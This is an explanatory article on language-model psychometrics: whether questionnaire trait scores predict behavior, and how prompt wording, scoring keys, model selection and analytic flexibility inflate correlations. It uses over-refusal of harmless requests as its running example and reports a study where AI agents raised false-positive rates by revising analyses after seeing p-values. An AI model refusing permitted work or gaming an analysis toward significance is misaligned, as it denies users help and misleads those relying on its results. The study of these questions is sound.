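# Preregistered criterion tasks and researcher degrees of freedom in language-model psychometrics

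## What does it mean for a language model's trait score to predict its behavior?

Language-model psychometrics uses psychological tests to describe large language models (LLMs), the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Researchers give a model a questionnaire and use its answers to compute a *trait score*, a number that stands for a disposition such as agreeableness, honesty or caution. The score is easy to obtain, and if it predicted how a model will treat its users, developers could avoid a lot of testing. Whether it does has to be tested, and the results depend partly on how researchers word the prompt, how they score the answers, which behavior they test and which models they include.

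*Criterion validity* is the degree to which a test score predicts an outcome outside the test. For language models, the outcome usually comes from a *criterion task*, a behavioral test separate from the questionnaire that produced the score.

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether self-reported caution predicts how often a language model refuses harmless requests. Such over-refusal is a familiar problem in models trained to decline dangerous requests, which may also decline to explain how to "kill" a frozen program. The researcher computes a caution score for each of 25 models, measures the share of harmless requests each model refuses, and correlates the scores with the refusal rates.

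### From answers to a trait score

*An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (Contreras, 2026) describes a study similar to this example. The questionnaire consists of statements about how language models behave, and one of its scales, "guardedness", covers caution and refusal. A typical statement in the style of this scale is "I decline requests that others might consider acceptable." Contreras gave the model each statement in a new conversation and instructed it to reply with a whole number from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

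Models generate text partly at random, so a model may rate the same statement 4 one time and 3 the next. Contreras therefore gave every statement to every model 30 times and averaged the ratings. For seven of the models, Contreras could also get the probability of each possible answer and calculate the expected score exactly. The scores from the two methods correlated at .999.

About half of Contreras's statements are reverse-keyed, meaning that agreement indicates less of the trait. One example is a statement about being willing to discuss uncomfortable topics when the user has a legitimate reason. Without such items, a model that agreed with everything would score as extremely cautious. On a 5-point scale, the scorer replaces a reverse-keyed answer *x* with 6 − *x*, then averages over all items and repetitions. If a model averages 3.5 on a statement about declining requests and 4.1 on a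 reverse-keyed one, the second becomes 1.9 and the two-item caution score is 2.7. The guardedness scale has 16 items, and each model's score is the average of 480 answers.

A score built this way can be very stable without its meaning being clear. *Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling* (2026) notes that such a score may reflect things other than a stable tendency, including the goals of the model's training, the framing of the prompt, and uncertainty about whether an item written for people applies to an AI system. Lin (2027), in *From Prompts to Constructs*, adds that a scale validated on humans is not valid for a model merely because the model can give plausible answers to it. Lin also discusses a strict view that a measure is valid only if the attribute exists in the thing measured and changes in the attribute cause changes in the score.

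Criterion validity doesn't require showing that the model has the trait. A developer could make good use of a caution score that tracked refusals without deciding whether the model has anything resembling human caution. But a caution score unrelated to any cautious behavior has little practical use, even if the model's answers are consistent.

### The criterion task and the correlation

To measure over-refusal, a researcher needs requests that a model ought to answer and a rule for deciding when it has refused. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) follows a common procedure, using two public collections of benign requests that sound risky: 962 prompts from OR-Bench, spread over ten sensitive categories, and 214 safe prompts from XSTest. An *LLM judge*, a language model that scores other models' behavior, labels each response as a direct answer, a direct refusal or an indirect refusal. The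 over-refusal rate is the share of responses labeled as either kind of refusal, averaged over the two collections.

Language models rarely refuse requests in everyday use. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives refusal rates for 100,000 prompts from WildChat, a collection of real users' conversations: 2.3% for Beam, 2.7% for Nemotron 3 Ultra and 4.3% for GPT-OSS-120B. Some of those prompts may have been harmful, so some of the refusals may have been appropriate. On a sample of 200 such prompts, GPT-OSS-120B would refuse about nine and Beam about five, a difference that could easily arise by chance. Because refusals are so rare, a researcher who wants to compare models needs either many ordinary requests or a set chosen to provoke refusals.

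The correlation coefficient *r* then summarizes how closely the trait scores *x* and the refusal rates *y* move together:

r = Σ(xᵢ − x̄)(yᵢ − ȳ) / √[Σ(xᵢ − x̄)² · Σ(yᵢ − ȳ)²]

Here x̄ and ȳ are the averages over all 25 models. The coefficient runs from −1 to +1. A positive value means models with higher caution scores tend to refuse more harmless requests, a negative value means they tend to refuse fewer, and a value near zero means the score is little or no help in predicting refusals with a straight line.

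*The Person-Situation Debate*, a chapter of a personality textbook published by W. W. Norton, helps interpret intermediate correlations. A correlation of .40 corresponds to predicting correctly about 70% of the time, compared with 50% by guessing. At that correlation, a researcher who knew only the 25 models' caution scores could correctly place 17 or 18 of them in the upper or lower half for refusals. At .20, the researcher could place about 15 correctly, compared with 12 or 13 by guessing.

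### Three designs that answer different questions

The caution example compares different models. Each model has one caution score and one refusal rate, and the correlation between the two across models is a *between-model correlation*. A buyer choosing among models would want this correlation because it helps them judge whether the model with the lower caution score will also refuse less.

A researcher can instead keep the model fixed, change its settings, and correlate its scores with its behavior across those settings. This gives a *within-model correlation*. Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, did this with 11 models. They combined three temperatures (the setting that controls how random the output is), three random seeds and three system prompts (standing instructions placed before the conversation), for 27 settings. With two contrasting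 framings of each task, that gave about 54 pairs of scores and behaviors per model. They computed a correlation within each model, then took a weighted average across models. A within-model correlation is evidence of whether a change in one model's score, say after a change of system prompt, comes with a change in its behavior.

The variation can also come from personas, characters that the researcher assigns by prompt. Kocielnik and colleagues tested each model under 30 character descriptions. The correlation is again computed within each model, but the differences now come from text that the researcher supplied. A model told to be a nervous archivist may rate itself as more cautious and refuse more requests than the same model told to be a stunt pilot. A high correlation shows that the model plays its assigned characters consistently, but not whether its score without a persona predicts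 its behavior without one.

These designs can give conflicting results even on the same data. In the invented data below, each cell shows a caution score and the share of harmless requests refused, for three models under three system prompts that increasingly stress care.

| Model | Little stress on care | Some stress | Strong stress | Model's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0, 7% | 2.2, 8% | 2.4, 9% | 2.2, 8% |
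| B | 3.0, 4% | 3.2, 5% | 3.4, 6% | 3.2, 5% |
| C | 4.0, 1% | 4.2, 2% | 4.4, 3% | 4.2, 2% |

Along each row, caution and refusals rise together, with a within-model correlation of +1 for every model. Down the last column, models with higher caution scores refuse less, and the between-model correlation is −1. Treating the nine cells as nine separate models would give a correlation of −.87 and hide the positive relation within each model.

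Ordinary causes can produce such a pattern. A prompt that stresses care can make a model both describe itself as more careful and refuse more often, while model C's developer has trained it to describe itself as careful and to avoid needless refusals. Similarly, fast typists make fewer errors than slow ones, even though any one typist makes more errors when speeding up.

Real data can show a similar split, though less neatly. In a card game that measures risk-taking, Kocielnik and colleagues found that models with higher average neuroticism scores took less risk (a standardized slope of .63 in the expected direction), but changes in the score within a model were associated with almost no change in risk-taking. The claim that "trait scores predict behavior" is therefore incomplete unless it specifies whether the comparison is between models or within one model.

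### How large a correlation to expect

The usual standard of comparison is human behavior, which questionnaires predict less well than intuition suggests. Kocielnik and colleagues put the usual limit on the correlation between a broad trait and a single specific behavior at about .20, citing Walter Mischel's *Personality and Assessment* (1968), which set off a long dispute over whether traits matter. W. W. Norton cites the same book for a higher limit of .30, or at most .40.

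Evidence from laboratory tasks favors the lower figure. *Dispositional cognitive effort investment and behavioral demand avoidance* cites a meta-analysis in which self-reported self-control correlated only .10 with tests of executive functioning (the mental skills used in planning and attention). *Prospective Memory, Personality, and Individual Differences* reports correlations of .09 to .10 between three broad traits and laboratory tests of whether people remember to do something they intended to do.

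Stated intentions predict behavior better than trait scores do. Armitage and Conner (2001), in *Efficacy of the Theory of Planned Behaviour*, reviewed 185 studies of the theory of planned behavior, which holds that doing a particular thing follows directly from the intention to do it. The theory accounted for 27% of the variance in behavior, and Kocielnik and colleagues cite a correlation of about .47 between intention and behavior from this review. *The theory of planned behaviour and discrete food choices* reports a correlation of .45 across 60 associations.

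The likely reason is that an intention item matches the behavior more closely, since it names the act, its target, the setting and the time, while a trait item covers caution in general. *Do Language Models Know When They'll Refuse?* (2026) uses something close to an intention measure. A model reads a specific request and predicts whether it will refuse, then receives the same request in a fresh conversation with no record of its prediction. Success on that test would not validate a broad caution scale, because the model makes its prediction after seeing the exact request on which it will be judged.

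The human figures come from comparing people with one another, so their nearest counterpart for models is the between-model correlation. Kocielnik and colleagues compare them with within-model correlations, which is informative about size, but the two are different quantities. A refusal rate also summarizes hundreds of responses, and W. W. Norton's chapter explains that average behavior is easier to predict than a single act because chance variations tend to cancel out. A good caution scale might therefore correlate above .20 with it.

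Small sample size is a harder problem to fix. *Prospective Memory, Personality, and Individual Differences* calculates that a study needs 194 people for an 80% chance of detecting a true correlation of .20, and 782 people for one of .10. With 25 models, a correlation has to reach about .40 in either direction to be statistically significant by the usual standard, meaning that a result at least that strong would occur less than 5% of the time if the true correlation were zero. A study of 25 models would therefore usually miss a true correlation of .20, and any significant correlation it did find would be at least about twice that size. A researcher who tries several versions of the analysis also has several chances to find a significant correlation by luck.

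### The replication crisis and the safeguards

In the replication crisis, psychologists discovered how much luck and selection had shaped their published findings. For *Estimating the reproducibility of psychological science* (2015), the Open Science Collaboration repeated 100 studies from three psychology journals. Of the replications, 36% had statistically significant results, compared with 97% of the original studies, and their effects were on average half as large. The problem extends beyond psychology. *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (Center for Open Science, 2026) reports that 49% of 164 papers from across the social and behavioral sciences replicated, and that effects fell from a correlation of .25 in the originals to .10 in the replications. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (Vaccaro, 2026) attributes the crisis largely to *researcher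 degrees of freedom*, the defensible choices in design, scoring, analysis and reporting that a researcher could have made differently. These choices can produce false positives even when researchers don't intend to deceive.

Three safeguards address this flexibility. *Preregistration* is a public, time-stamped record of the hypotheses, methods and analyses, made before the data are collected. *Multiverse analysis* means running a study with every defensible combination of choices and reporting all the results. Researchers use a *held-out criterion task* only once, for the final test, and not to build the scale, choose the prompts or select the hypothesis. Machine-learning researchers keep test sets apart from their training data for the same reason.

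## How do undisclosed choices create or inflate a correlation?

A *false positive* is a statistically significant result where no real relationship exists. If the true relationship is zero, a researcher who runs a single planned test at the usual significance threshold has a 5% chance of getting one. That chance rises if the researcher can try several reasonable analyses and report the one that gave a significant result, which is called *p-hacking*. The name comes from the p-value, the probability of a result at least as strong as the observed one if the true relationship were zero.

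### Four ordinary choices

Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2011), in *False-Positive Psychology*, simulated experiments comparing two groups of 20 people. They drew all the data at random from one distribution, so any significant difference was a false positive. They then allowed four researcher degrees of freedom and counted how many of 15,000 runs had at least one significant result among the available analyses.

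| Freedom | False-positive rate | Possible counterpart in the caution study |
|---|---|---|
| Two outcome measures, or their average | 9.5% | Two collections of harmless requests, or their average |
| Ten more people per group if the first test fails | 7.7% | More models if the first 25 show nothing |
| Adjusting for gender in one of two ways, or not at all | 11.7% | Adjusting for model size, or not |
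| Three conditions, any one of which can be dropped | 12.6% | Leaving out one developer's models |
| The first two together | 14.4% | |
| The first three together | 30.9% | |
| All four together | 60.7% | |

Each researcher degree of freedom alone adds between 3 and 8 percentage points to the false-positive rate. A researcher who uses all four is more likely than not to get a significant result when no effect exists. Even with a significance threshold of 1%, the false-positive rate was 21.5%.

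Simmons and colleagues also demonstrated this with real people. They reported that students who had listened to the Beatles' "When I'm Sixty-Four" were nearly a year and a half younger, by their birth dates, than students who had heard another song (p = .040). Every number was accurate, but the report left out a third group who had heard a third song and didn't mention that the researchers had checked the results after about every ten participants. They had also collected about ten other measures before settling on father's age as a control variable. Without that control, the difference was not significant (p = .33).

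The 61% figure is the simulated error rate for a researcher who uses all four freedoms on an effect that doesn't exist. The simulation doesn't estimate how many researchers do this, so it doesn't show how common false positives are in psychology. *Estimating the False Discovery Risk of Psychology Science* (Replication Index, 2022) notes that many later articles nevertheless cite it as evidence of a high rate. At least one of the freedoms is in common use, though. In a survey cited in *Big little lies* (Stefan and Schönbrodt, 2023), more than 60% of respondents admitted to selectively reporting outcome measures.

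### When a single analysis is enough

Undisclosed choices can create or inflate a correlation even when a researcher runs only one test. Gelman and Loken (2013), in *The garden of forking paths*, distinguish between trying many tests to report the best one and running a single test that would have been different if the data had looked different. They think most researchers do the second, usually without noticing.

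Suppose the researcher in the caution study plots 25 caution scores against 25 refusal rates and sees a weak upward trend. One model is far from the trend, with a low caution score and a very high refusal rate. The researcher investigates, finds that the provider's safety filter blocks many requests before they reach the model, and excludes it. The correlation for the other 24 is .43, which is significant. The exclusion is reasonable, and the researcher has computed only one correlation. But if the same model had been close to the trend line, the researcher would have had no reason to investigate it and would have kept it in.

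A p-value describes what would happen over all the data sets that chance could have produced, so calculating it correctly requires knowing which analysis the researcher would have run on each of them. Gelman (2016), in *The problems with p-values are not just with p-values*, therefore argues that disclosing every analysis actually performed isn't enough.

One of Gelman and Loken's examples is a published psychology study that reported women were more likely to wear red or pink at peak fertility. The researchers combined the two colors, but a difference in red alone or pink alone would also have fitted their theory. They compared days 6–14 of the menstrual cycle with all other days, while another study published in the same journal that year compared days 7–14 with days 17–25 and left out the rest. Each team could defend its own choice of days, and probably the other team's too.

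Some choices that depend on the data don't raise the false-positive rate. *The garden of forking paths* (Rubin, 2017), a commentary on Gelman and Loken's paper of the same name, gives the example of dropping a questionnaire item because it lowers the scale's internal consistency in the sample. Suppose the researcher does this without looking at the refusal rates, and those rates are truly unrelated to the answers. The false-positive rate then stays at 5%, because the refusals are also unrelated to the shortened scale. The rate rises when the outcome can influence the choice, as when a researcher keeps the items that correlate best with refusals.

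### 120 ways to test one hypothesis

The chance of a false positive in the caution study depends on how far from zero a correlation across its 25 models can be by luck. This is easiest to calculate with Fisher's transformation, z = ½ ln[(1 + r)/(1 − r)], which gives the correlation a roughly normal distribution. The standard error of z, its typical distance from the true value, is 1/√(N − 3). For 25 models that is 1/√22, or about .21. A result is significant when z is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero, or beyond .42 in either direction. Converting .42 back to a correlation gives the threshold of about .40 given earlier.

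A single test of a true zero has a 95% chance of correctly finding nothing. If a researcher runs *k* independent tests, the chance that at least one is significant is

1 − .95ᵏ

The chance of at least one false positive in k independent tests at the 5% level is 1 − 0.95^k, or 64% for 20 tests. In Stefan and Schönbrodt's simulations, a researcher who could choose among ten unrelated outcomes got a false positive about 40% of the time, which matches the formula. Larger samples did not lower this rate, because the effect needed for significance shrinks along with the random error.

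Twenty tests is a modest number for a study of language models. Suppose the researcher is considering:

- five wordings of the questionnaire prompt
- two scoring keys (all 16 items, or only those that mention refusing)
- four measures of over-refusal (OR-Bench or XSTest, with or without indirect refusals)
- three sets of models (all 25, or either of two slightly smaller sets)

One complete set of such choices is a *specification*, and there are 5 × 2 × 4 × 3 = 120 of them.

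If the 120 tests were independent, at least one would be significant 99.8% of the time. They aren't independent, because they use mostly the same models, the same questionnaire items and related measures of refusal. If the models with high caution scores happen to refuse a lot on OR-Bench, they will probably refuse a lot on XSTest too. Trying XSTest as well therefore adds less chance of a lucky result than an independent test would.

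Ulrich and Miller (2020), in *Questionable research practices may have little effect on replicability*, calculate the probability that at least one of several overlapping tests is significant as one minus the probability that every test statistic stays within the threshold. The table shows the results of applying this formula to 120 two-sided tests when the true correlation is zero, assuming that all pairs of test statistics are equally correlated.

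| Correlation between test statistics | Chance of at least one significant result | Average number significant, when any are |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.8% | 6 |
| .5 | 81% | 7 |
| .8 | 38% | 16 |
| .9 | 23% | 26 |

Overlap greatly lowers the error rate, but even at an overlap of .9 the rate is more than four times the nominal 5%. In a real study, some pairs of specifications would agree closely and others hardly at all, so no single row will fit exactly. The calculation also treats the 25 models as unrelated, although models from the same developer are related.

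On average, 5% of the tests (6 of the 120) are significant by chance, however much they overlap. But the last column shows that when the tests overlap heavily, these false positives cluster, so most researchers find none and a minority find dozens. A researcher in that minority could truthfully write that the correlation "held across 26 combinations of prompts, scoring keys and refusal measures". A reader would take this as strong evidence, even though all 26 results could come from a single chance feature of the sample of models.

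### Why significant correlations come out too large

Suppose instead that caution does predict refusals, with a true correlation of .20. A study of 25 models would detect it only about 16% of the time. Since only correlations beyond .40 count as significant, the significant positive ones would average about .48, more than twice the true value.

Ioannidis (2008), in *Why Most Discovered True Associations Are Inflated*, explains that effects are overestimated whenever a study has too little data to detect them reliably and researchers count only significant results as discoveries. This inflation doesn't require p-hacking. The remedy is a larger sample. With 194 models, the average significant correlation would be about .22, but few studies can include that many distinct models.

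A correlation of .48 would also exceed the usual limits for people. A reader might conclude that questionnaires work better on language models than on people, when the study was only too small for a modest correlation to reach significance.

Flexible analysis adds to the inflation. Ioannidis analyzed one simulated data set of 250 people in several defensible ways, varying the adjustments, the exclusions and the classification of five ambiguous cases. The estimated odds ratio ranged from 1.48 to 2.88, where 1 means no association. The caution study also has ambiguous cases. For example, an LLM judge could label a response that gives half an answer and a warning as either an answer or an indirect refusal. A researcher who picks the largest of 20 independent correlations will get about .37 on average, even when every true correlation is zero.

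A stricter significance threshold reduces false positives but makes the inflation worse. *Big Correlations in Little Studies* (Yarkoni, 2009) attributes the grossly inflated correlations in brain-imaging research mainly to small samples combined with strict thresholds. *Functional MRI in Health Psychology and beyond* (Yarkoni, 2011) calculates that with 20 people and a threshold of p < .001, no correlation below .67 can be significant. In the caution study, the standard correction for 120 tests would require a correlation of about .65. A true correlation of .20 would almost never pass, and if it did, the published estimate would be more than three times the true value.

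Simmons and colleagues also object that nobody can say exactly how many choices contributed to a given finding, so the size of such a correction becomes another choice for the researcher.

### Choosing the predicted sign afterwards

A researcher who finds a correlation of −.45 between self-reported caution and refusals could present it as a success, because a carefully trained model might describe itself as careful and also be better at recognizing that a request is harmless. A positive correlation would have been easy to explain too, since models trained to be wary describe themselves as cautious and refuse more.

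The usual 5% error rate is split evenly between positive and negative correlations. A researcher who commits to a positive correlation beforehand therefore has a 2.5% chance of a false confirmation, while one who would accept either sign has a 5% chance. If the researcher sees the sign first and then runs a one-sided test in that direction, the required correlation falls from .40 to about .34 and the false positive rate rises to 10%.

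Gelman and Loken find the same freedom in an experiment on extrasensory perception, in which students seemed to guess the future position of erotic pictures slightly better than chance. The experimenter told critics that he had predicted this result from earlier research. Gelman and Loken accept his account of his motives, but note that guesses significantly worse than chance would also have fitted the theory, because arousal might interfere with precognition.

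It is legitimate to test whether caution is related to refusals in either direction, and an ordinary two-sided test does this with its stated error rate. A significant result is evidence that some relationship exists, but it is much weaker evidence for a theory the researcher chose after seeing whether the correlation was positive or negative.

A researcher who tries many specifications can find both positive and negative effects to choose from. Vaccaro tested language models for anchoring, the tendency of an initial number to pull later estimates toward it, under 2,430 specifications that varied choices such as the model family, system prompt, question and treatment of outliers. The effect ranged from strongly negative to strongly positive. A researcher could have reported human-like anchoring, no anchoring or the reverse, and supported any of these conclusions with results from several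 models.

### Cheap runs that leave no trace

This arithmetic also applies to research on people, but a new attempt is faster and cheaper with a language model. A psychologist who wants to try a different questionnaire wording on people has to recruit and pay a new sample, so most of the flexibility comes after the data are collected. With a language model, the researcher can also change the prompt and collect new data. Vaccaro says that trying another configuration takes seconds and costs pennies, and notes that a published paper may show no sign of the prompts and models that the researcher tried and dropped. *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models* (2025) discusses using models to simulate human survey respondents, and calls such research "equally, if not more, susceptible" to these problems compared with research on people.

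Standard estimates of the damage from p-hacking may be too low for this field. Stefan and Schönbrodt assume that researchers don't automate the search, and Ulrich and Miller consider eight attempts a reasonable upper limit. But a researcher who studies language models already has a script that sends prompts and scores the answers, and can loop it over all 120 specifications with a few more lines of code.

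Vaccaro discusses the view of Horton and colleagues that preregistration has little benefit when an experiment costs "$1 and 30 seconds". They reason that cost limits how much researchers can search only when experiments are expensive. Vaccaro replies that researchers need some other restraint precisely because these experiments are cheap.

Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026), in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, explain why checking a result by rerunning the experiment can mislead. They gave models tasks with known answers, such as judging whether peer reviews from 2020, before chatbots were widely available, were written by AI. On one model, seven configurations of prompts and settings produced a false effect. The threshold for an effect was low; for the peer reviews, labeling just 3% as AI-written was enough. A skeptic who reran one of those configurations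 on the same model would probably get the same false result and might take it as confirmation.

This weakness is greater in the caution study. With hundreds of answers per model, random variation in the answers nearly disappears, so a second run on the same 25 models will give almost the same correlation as the first. If the correlation arose by chance from the choice of models, or from an odd effect of one prompt, the second run will reproduce it.

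### Does honesty protect a researcher?

Researchers often respond to such criticism by saying that they didn't go fishing for results. Gelman (2018), in *People are missing the point on Wansink*, worries that talk of "p-hacking" encourages this defense, because researchers who know they haven't cheated conclude that their work is fine. Simmons and colleagues likewise trace the problem to ambiguity combined with the wish for a significant result. In about 30 articles on reaction times, they found that the cutoff for excluding responses as "too slow" ranged from one to five seconds. Any of these cutoffs might be right, so a researcher can sincerely come to believe in the one that produces a significant result.

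A stronger version of the defense is that the researcher would have run the same analysis whatever the data had shown. If so, the 5% error rate is correct. Gelman and Loken doubt this claim in most cases. Researchers on the same topic make different choices, and anyone who had settled the analysis beforehand could easily have registered it. A laboratory that has used the same prompt, scoring key and exclusion rules in its last ten studies could make the claim more credibly, but most language-model questionnaires are too new for such a record.

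Other researchers concede that different data would have led them to write a different paper, and say that a paper should report what its authors found. Gelman and Loken are sympathetic to this view. But a researcher who takes it gives up the p-value, and can report the correlation only as an *exploratory* finding that suggests a hypothesis for a later test.

Ulrich and Miller point out that searching through analyses also helps researchers detect real effects, and in their calculations this offsets much of the harm to replication. Suppose that half of all hypotheses like the one in the caution study are true, with a correlation of .20, and half are false. A researcher who runs one planned test on 25 models will find 16% of the true correlations and get false positives on 5% of the others, so about 24% of the significant findings will be false. If the researcher searches 120 specifications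 whose test statistics correlate at .8, the two rates rise to 59% and 38%, and about 39% of the significant findings will be false. The share of significant findings that are false therefore rises much less than the false positive rate does. If true effects are rare, most significant findings will be false even without a search.

Searching through analyses can inflate false positives even when the analyst has no wish to publish. In *Recursively Self-Improving LLM Agents with Causality-Driven Exploration* (2026), eleven language models analyzed simulated experiments with no true effect and told a product team whether the effect was significant. Each model could revise its analysis over ten rounds, seeing the estimate and p-value each time. The false-positive rate rose from the expected 5% to between 9.6% and 12.5%, depending on the model. When the models had to fix each round's analysis before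 seeing that round's data, the rate was between 5.4% and 7.9%. The researchers then reran the analyses from this second condition on the complete data and picked the most significant one for each experiment, which raised the rate to between 8.8% and 12.1%.

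## How much do the prompt and the scoring key change a trait score?

A different prompt or scoring key can affect criterion validity only if it changes some models' scores more than others'. For example, a new prompt that raises every model's caution score by half a point doesn't change the correlation with refusals, but one that raises only some of the scores can change the models' ranking and make the correlation rise, disappear or change sign.

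### Instructions, items and answer options

A researcher first has to choose a prompt. Gupta, Song and Anumanchipalli (2023), in *Self-Assessment Tests are Unreliable Measures of LLM Personality*, gave a 300-item personality inventory to ChatGPT and three sizes of Meta's Llama 2. They used one prompt from each of three earlier studies. One listed the answer options by letter, one listed them by number, and one asked for a rating from 1 to 5 without listing options. They then ran each prompt again with the scale reversed. The table shows the extraversion scores.

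| Prompt | ChatGPT | Llama 2 70B | Llama 2 13B | Llama 2 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lettered options | 4.57 | 4.23 | 3.98 | 3.71 |
| Lettered, reversed | 4.02 | 4.17 | 3.97 | 2.93 |
| Numbered options | 3.22 | 2.93 | 2.68 | 2.87 |
| Numbered, reversed | 3.72 | 3.31 | 3.41 | 3.02 |
| Rating only | 2.47 | 4.09 | 4.32 | 2.37 |
| Rating only, reversed | 3.60 | 3.63 | 3.28 | 4.70 |

Switching from lettered to numbered options lowered all four scores by about a point and mostly preserved their order. With the rating prompt, ChatGPT dropped from first to third, and reversing the scale then moved the smallest Llama model from last place to first. Across all five traits, 29 of 30 comparisons between prompts were statistically significant for ChatGPT, and 19 to 26 were significant for the Llama models. Gupta and colleagues cite studies in which reversing the options made no difference to people's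 scores.

Some of these differences could come from the scoring. On all five traits, ChatGPT's scores under the rating prompt and its reversed version are about equally far from 3, on opposite sides. That would happen if ChatGPT gave about the same numbers regardless of which end of the scale meant agreement. It would also happen if the scoring didn't account for the reversal.

Rewording the prompt tends to change newer models' scores less, though the effect varies by model. *Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling* compares two prompts with the same meaning on nine models. Scores changed relatively little for GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4-mini, and more for other models. The researchers ran one prompt in April 2026 and the other in June, so changes to the models in between may explain part of the difference in scores.

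Researchers also choose the item format. Contreras wrote direct statements and four-option scenarios about the same behaviors, and the 25 models' rankings on the two formats were unrelated (average correlation −.07). A researcher could defend either format as a measure of caution.

Lin describes an experiment by Oh and Demberg in which changing the option labels from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" reversed many of the moral preferences that GPT models had seemed to show.

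### Five personas and 625 prompts

These studies show that prompts change scores, but not whether the changes are large compared with the differences a questionnaire is supposed to detect. Schwager, Hau and colleagues (2026), in *The Unsampled Truth*, measured both in one design. They chose five personas, such as a 28-year-old DIY enthusiast who puts off reviewing her finances. They then prepared five versions of each of four other parts of the prompt:

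- the wording of the persona description
- the task instruction
- the wording of the questionnaire item
- the option symbols (1–5, I–V, A–E, a–e or x1–x5)

Combining these versions gives 5⁴ = 625 prompts for each persona and item, all intended to mean the same thing. With five personas, each model received 3,125 prompts per item. The items came from the Big Five Inventory, which measures five broad personality traits, and the Short Dark Triad, which covers narcissism, Machiavellianism and psychopathy. Schwager and colleagues tested 13 open-weight models, which anyone can download, with 0.6 to 14 billion learned parameters.

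For each prompt, they recorded the probability the model assigned to each of the five answers. They compared these distributions using the 1-Wasserstein distance, which is the least movement of probability needed to turn one distribution into the other. If one prompt makes a model certain to answer 3 and another makes it certain to answer 4, the distance is 1. If only half the probability moves from 3 to 4, the distance is 0.5.

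For the same persona and item, answers to two supposedly equivalent prompts differed by an average of 0.50 to 1.05 scale points on the Big Five Inventory, depending on the model. This measure also includes differences in the spread of the answers, so the average answer may have moved less. In most models, changing the instruction or the option symbols had a larger effect than paraphrasing the persona or the item.

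Schwager and colleagues then calculated how much of the variation in answers each part of the prompt explained. They combined the results into an artifact share:

artifact share = A / (A + P)

Here P is the proportion of variation explained by which persona the model received, and A is the sum of the proportions explained by the other four parts. On the Big Five Inventory, the artifact share exceeded 50% for "a substantial share" of the 44 items, which the paper elsewhere describes as most items in most models. On the Short Dark Triad, the median item's artifact share was between 80% and 100% in most models.

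An artifact share above 50% is easier to reach than it sounds, because the formula counts four sources of artifact and only one persona effect. If all five were the same size, the artifact share would be 80%. The persona effect also depends on the personas chosen. A description of someone's hobbies and finances gives little information about whether that person manipulates others, which may explain the worse results on the dark traits. The instructions are also not perfectly equivalent, since one is to respond "in a way that matches your description" and another is only to say how much the statement applies.

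The models were small, so the results may not hold for larger ones. The persona effect grew stronger toward 14 billion parameters, but some items still had artifact shares above 50% at that size. Llama and Qwen models became more stable as they got larger, while the larger Ministral and Gemma models were less stable than the smallest ones. Schwager and colleagues therefore don't extend their conclusion to proprietary models such as ChatGPT and Claude. The caution study also compares 25 models without personas, and the differences between them could be larger or smaller than those between five personas.

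### Collecting the answers

The researcher can present each item in a new conversation, as Contreras did, or present them all in one. In a single conversation, the model's input includes its earlier answers, and Lin warns that a model can then appear consistent only because its later answers follow from its first. The order of the questions can matter too. *CAPE* (2025), a framework for testing personality with earlier questions kept in the conversation, compares random order, grouping by trait and rotating through the traits. The profiles of GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 Turbo were stable, but those of Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.1 8B shifted considerably, especially when the items were grouped by trait.

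Temperature and the method of reading the answer also affect the score. Suppose a model gives a 45% probability to answer 3, 40% to answer 4 and 15% to answer 5. At temperature zero it always answers 3. At temperature 1, the average of many sampled answers approaches 3.7, which is also the score calculated directly from the probabilities. If the researcher rounds that value, the score is 4. Results at temperature zero are nearly perfectly repeatable, but Lin points out that this setting may not reflect how people normally use the model.

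Some models decline to answer. Gupta and colleagues could not test GPT-4 in 2023 because it would not respond to personality questionnaires. In *Measuring Behavioural Signatures*, the proportion of items with no valid answer after five attempts ranged from 1.9% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite to 37.8% for DeepSeek V3.2. The researchers kept the first valid answer, so a model that declines an item four times out of five still has a 67% chance of being recorded as answering it (1 − .8⁵).

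Refusals are a serious problem for a caution scale, because declining to answer may itself be cautious. Suppose a model answers 10 of 16 items with an average score of 2.5 and declines the other six. If the researcher averages only the valid answers, as *Measuring Behavioural Signatures* does, the caution score is 2.5. Counting each refusal as a neutral 3 gives 2.7, and counting it as a maximally cautious 5 gives 3.4. Items written for language models may largely avoid the problem. When Contreras used such items, every model refused fewer than 0.1% of them.

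### A model that agrees with everything

*Acquiescence* is the tendency to agree with statements regardless of their content. Braun (2025), in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, cites an estimate of about 10% for its size in people. How well reverse-keyed items protect against it depends on how many there are and how the researcher scores them.

Suppose a model answers 5 (strongly agree) to every item on a 16-item caution scale. It agrees both that it declines borderline requests and that it is happy to help with them. The table shows its caution score under different scoring keys.

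| Scoring key | Caution score |
|---|---|
| 8 reverse-keyed items, correctly reversed | 3.0 (neutral) |
| 4 reverse-keyed items, correctly reversed | 4.0 (cautious) |
| 8 reverse-keyed items, mistakenly left unreversed | 5.0 (extremely cautious) |
| Forward-keyed items only | 5.0 (extremely cautious) |
| Reverse-keyed items only | 1.0 (not cautious at all) |

The answers are identical in every row. Even the neutral score of 3.0 is easy to misread, because a model that answered 3 to every item would get the same score. A balanced key stops agreement from counting as caution, but it doesn't show that the model is moderately cautious.

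Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, express this with a simple model. An answer depends on the trait θ and on a response bias *b*, which pushes answers toward one end of the scale regardless of content. If F is the average raw answer to forward-keyed items, R is the average raw answer to reverse-keyed items, and the midpoint is 3, the estimates are

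θ = 3 + (F − R)/2  
b = (F + R)/2 − 3

For the model that always answers 5, θ is 3 and *b* is 2. The two-item example given earlier, with averages of 3.5 and 4.1, has a trait estimate of 2.7 and a bias of 0.8 toward agreement. It follows that if a proportion *p* of the items is reverse-keyed, the ordinary trait score equals

θ + (1 − 2p)b

The bias disappears only when exactly half the items are reverse-keyed. With no such items, all of it goes into the score.

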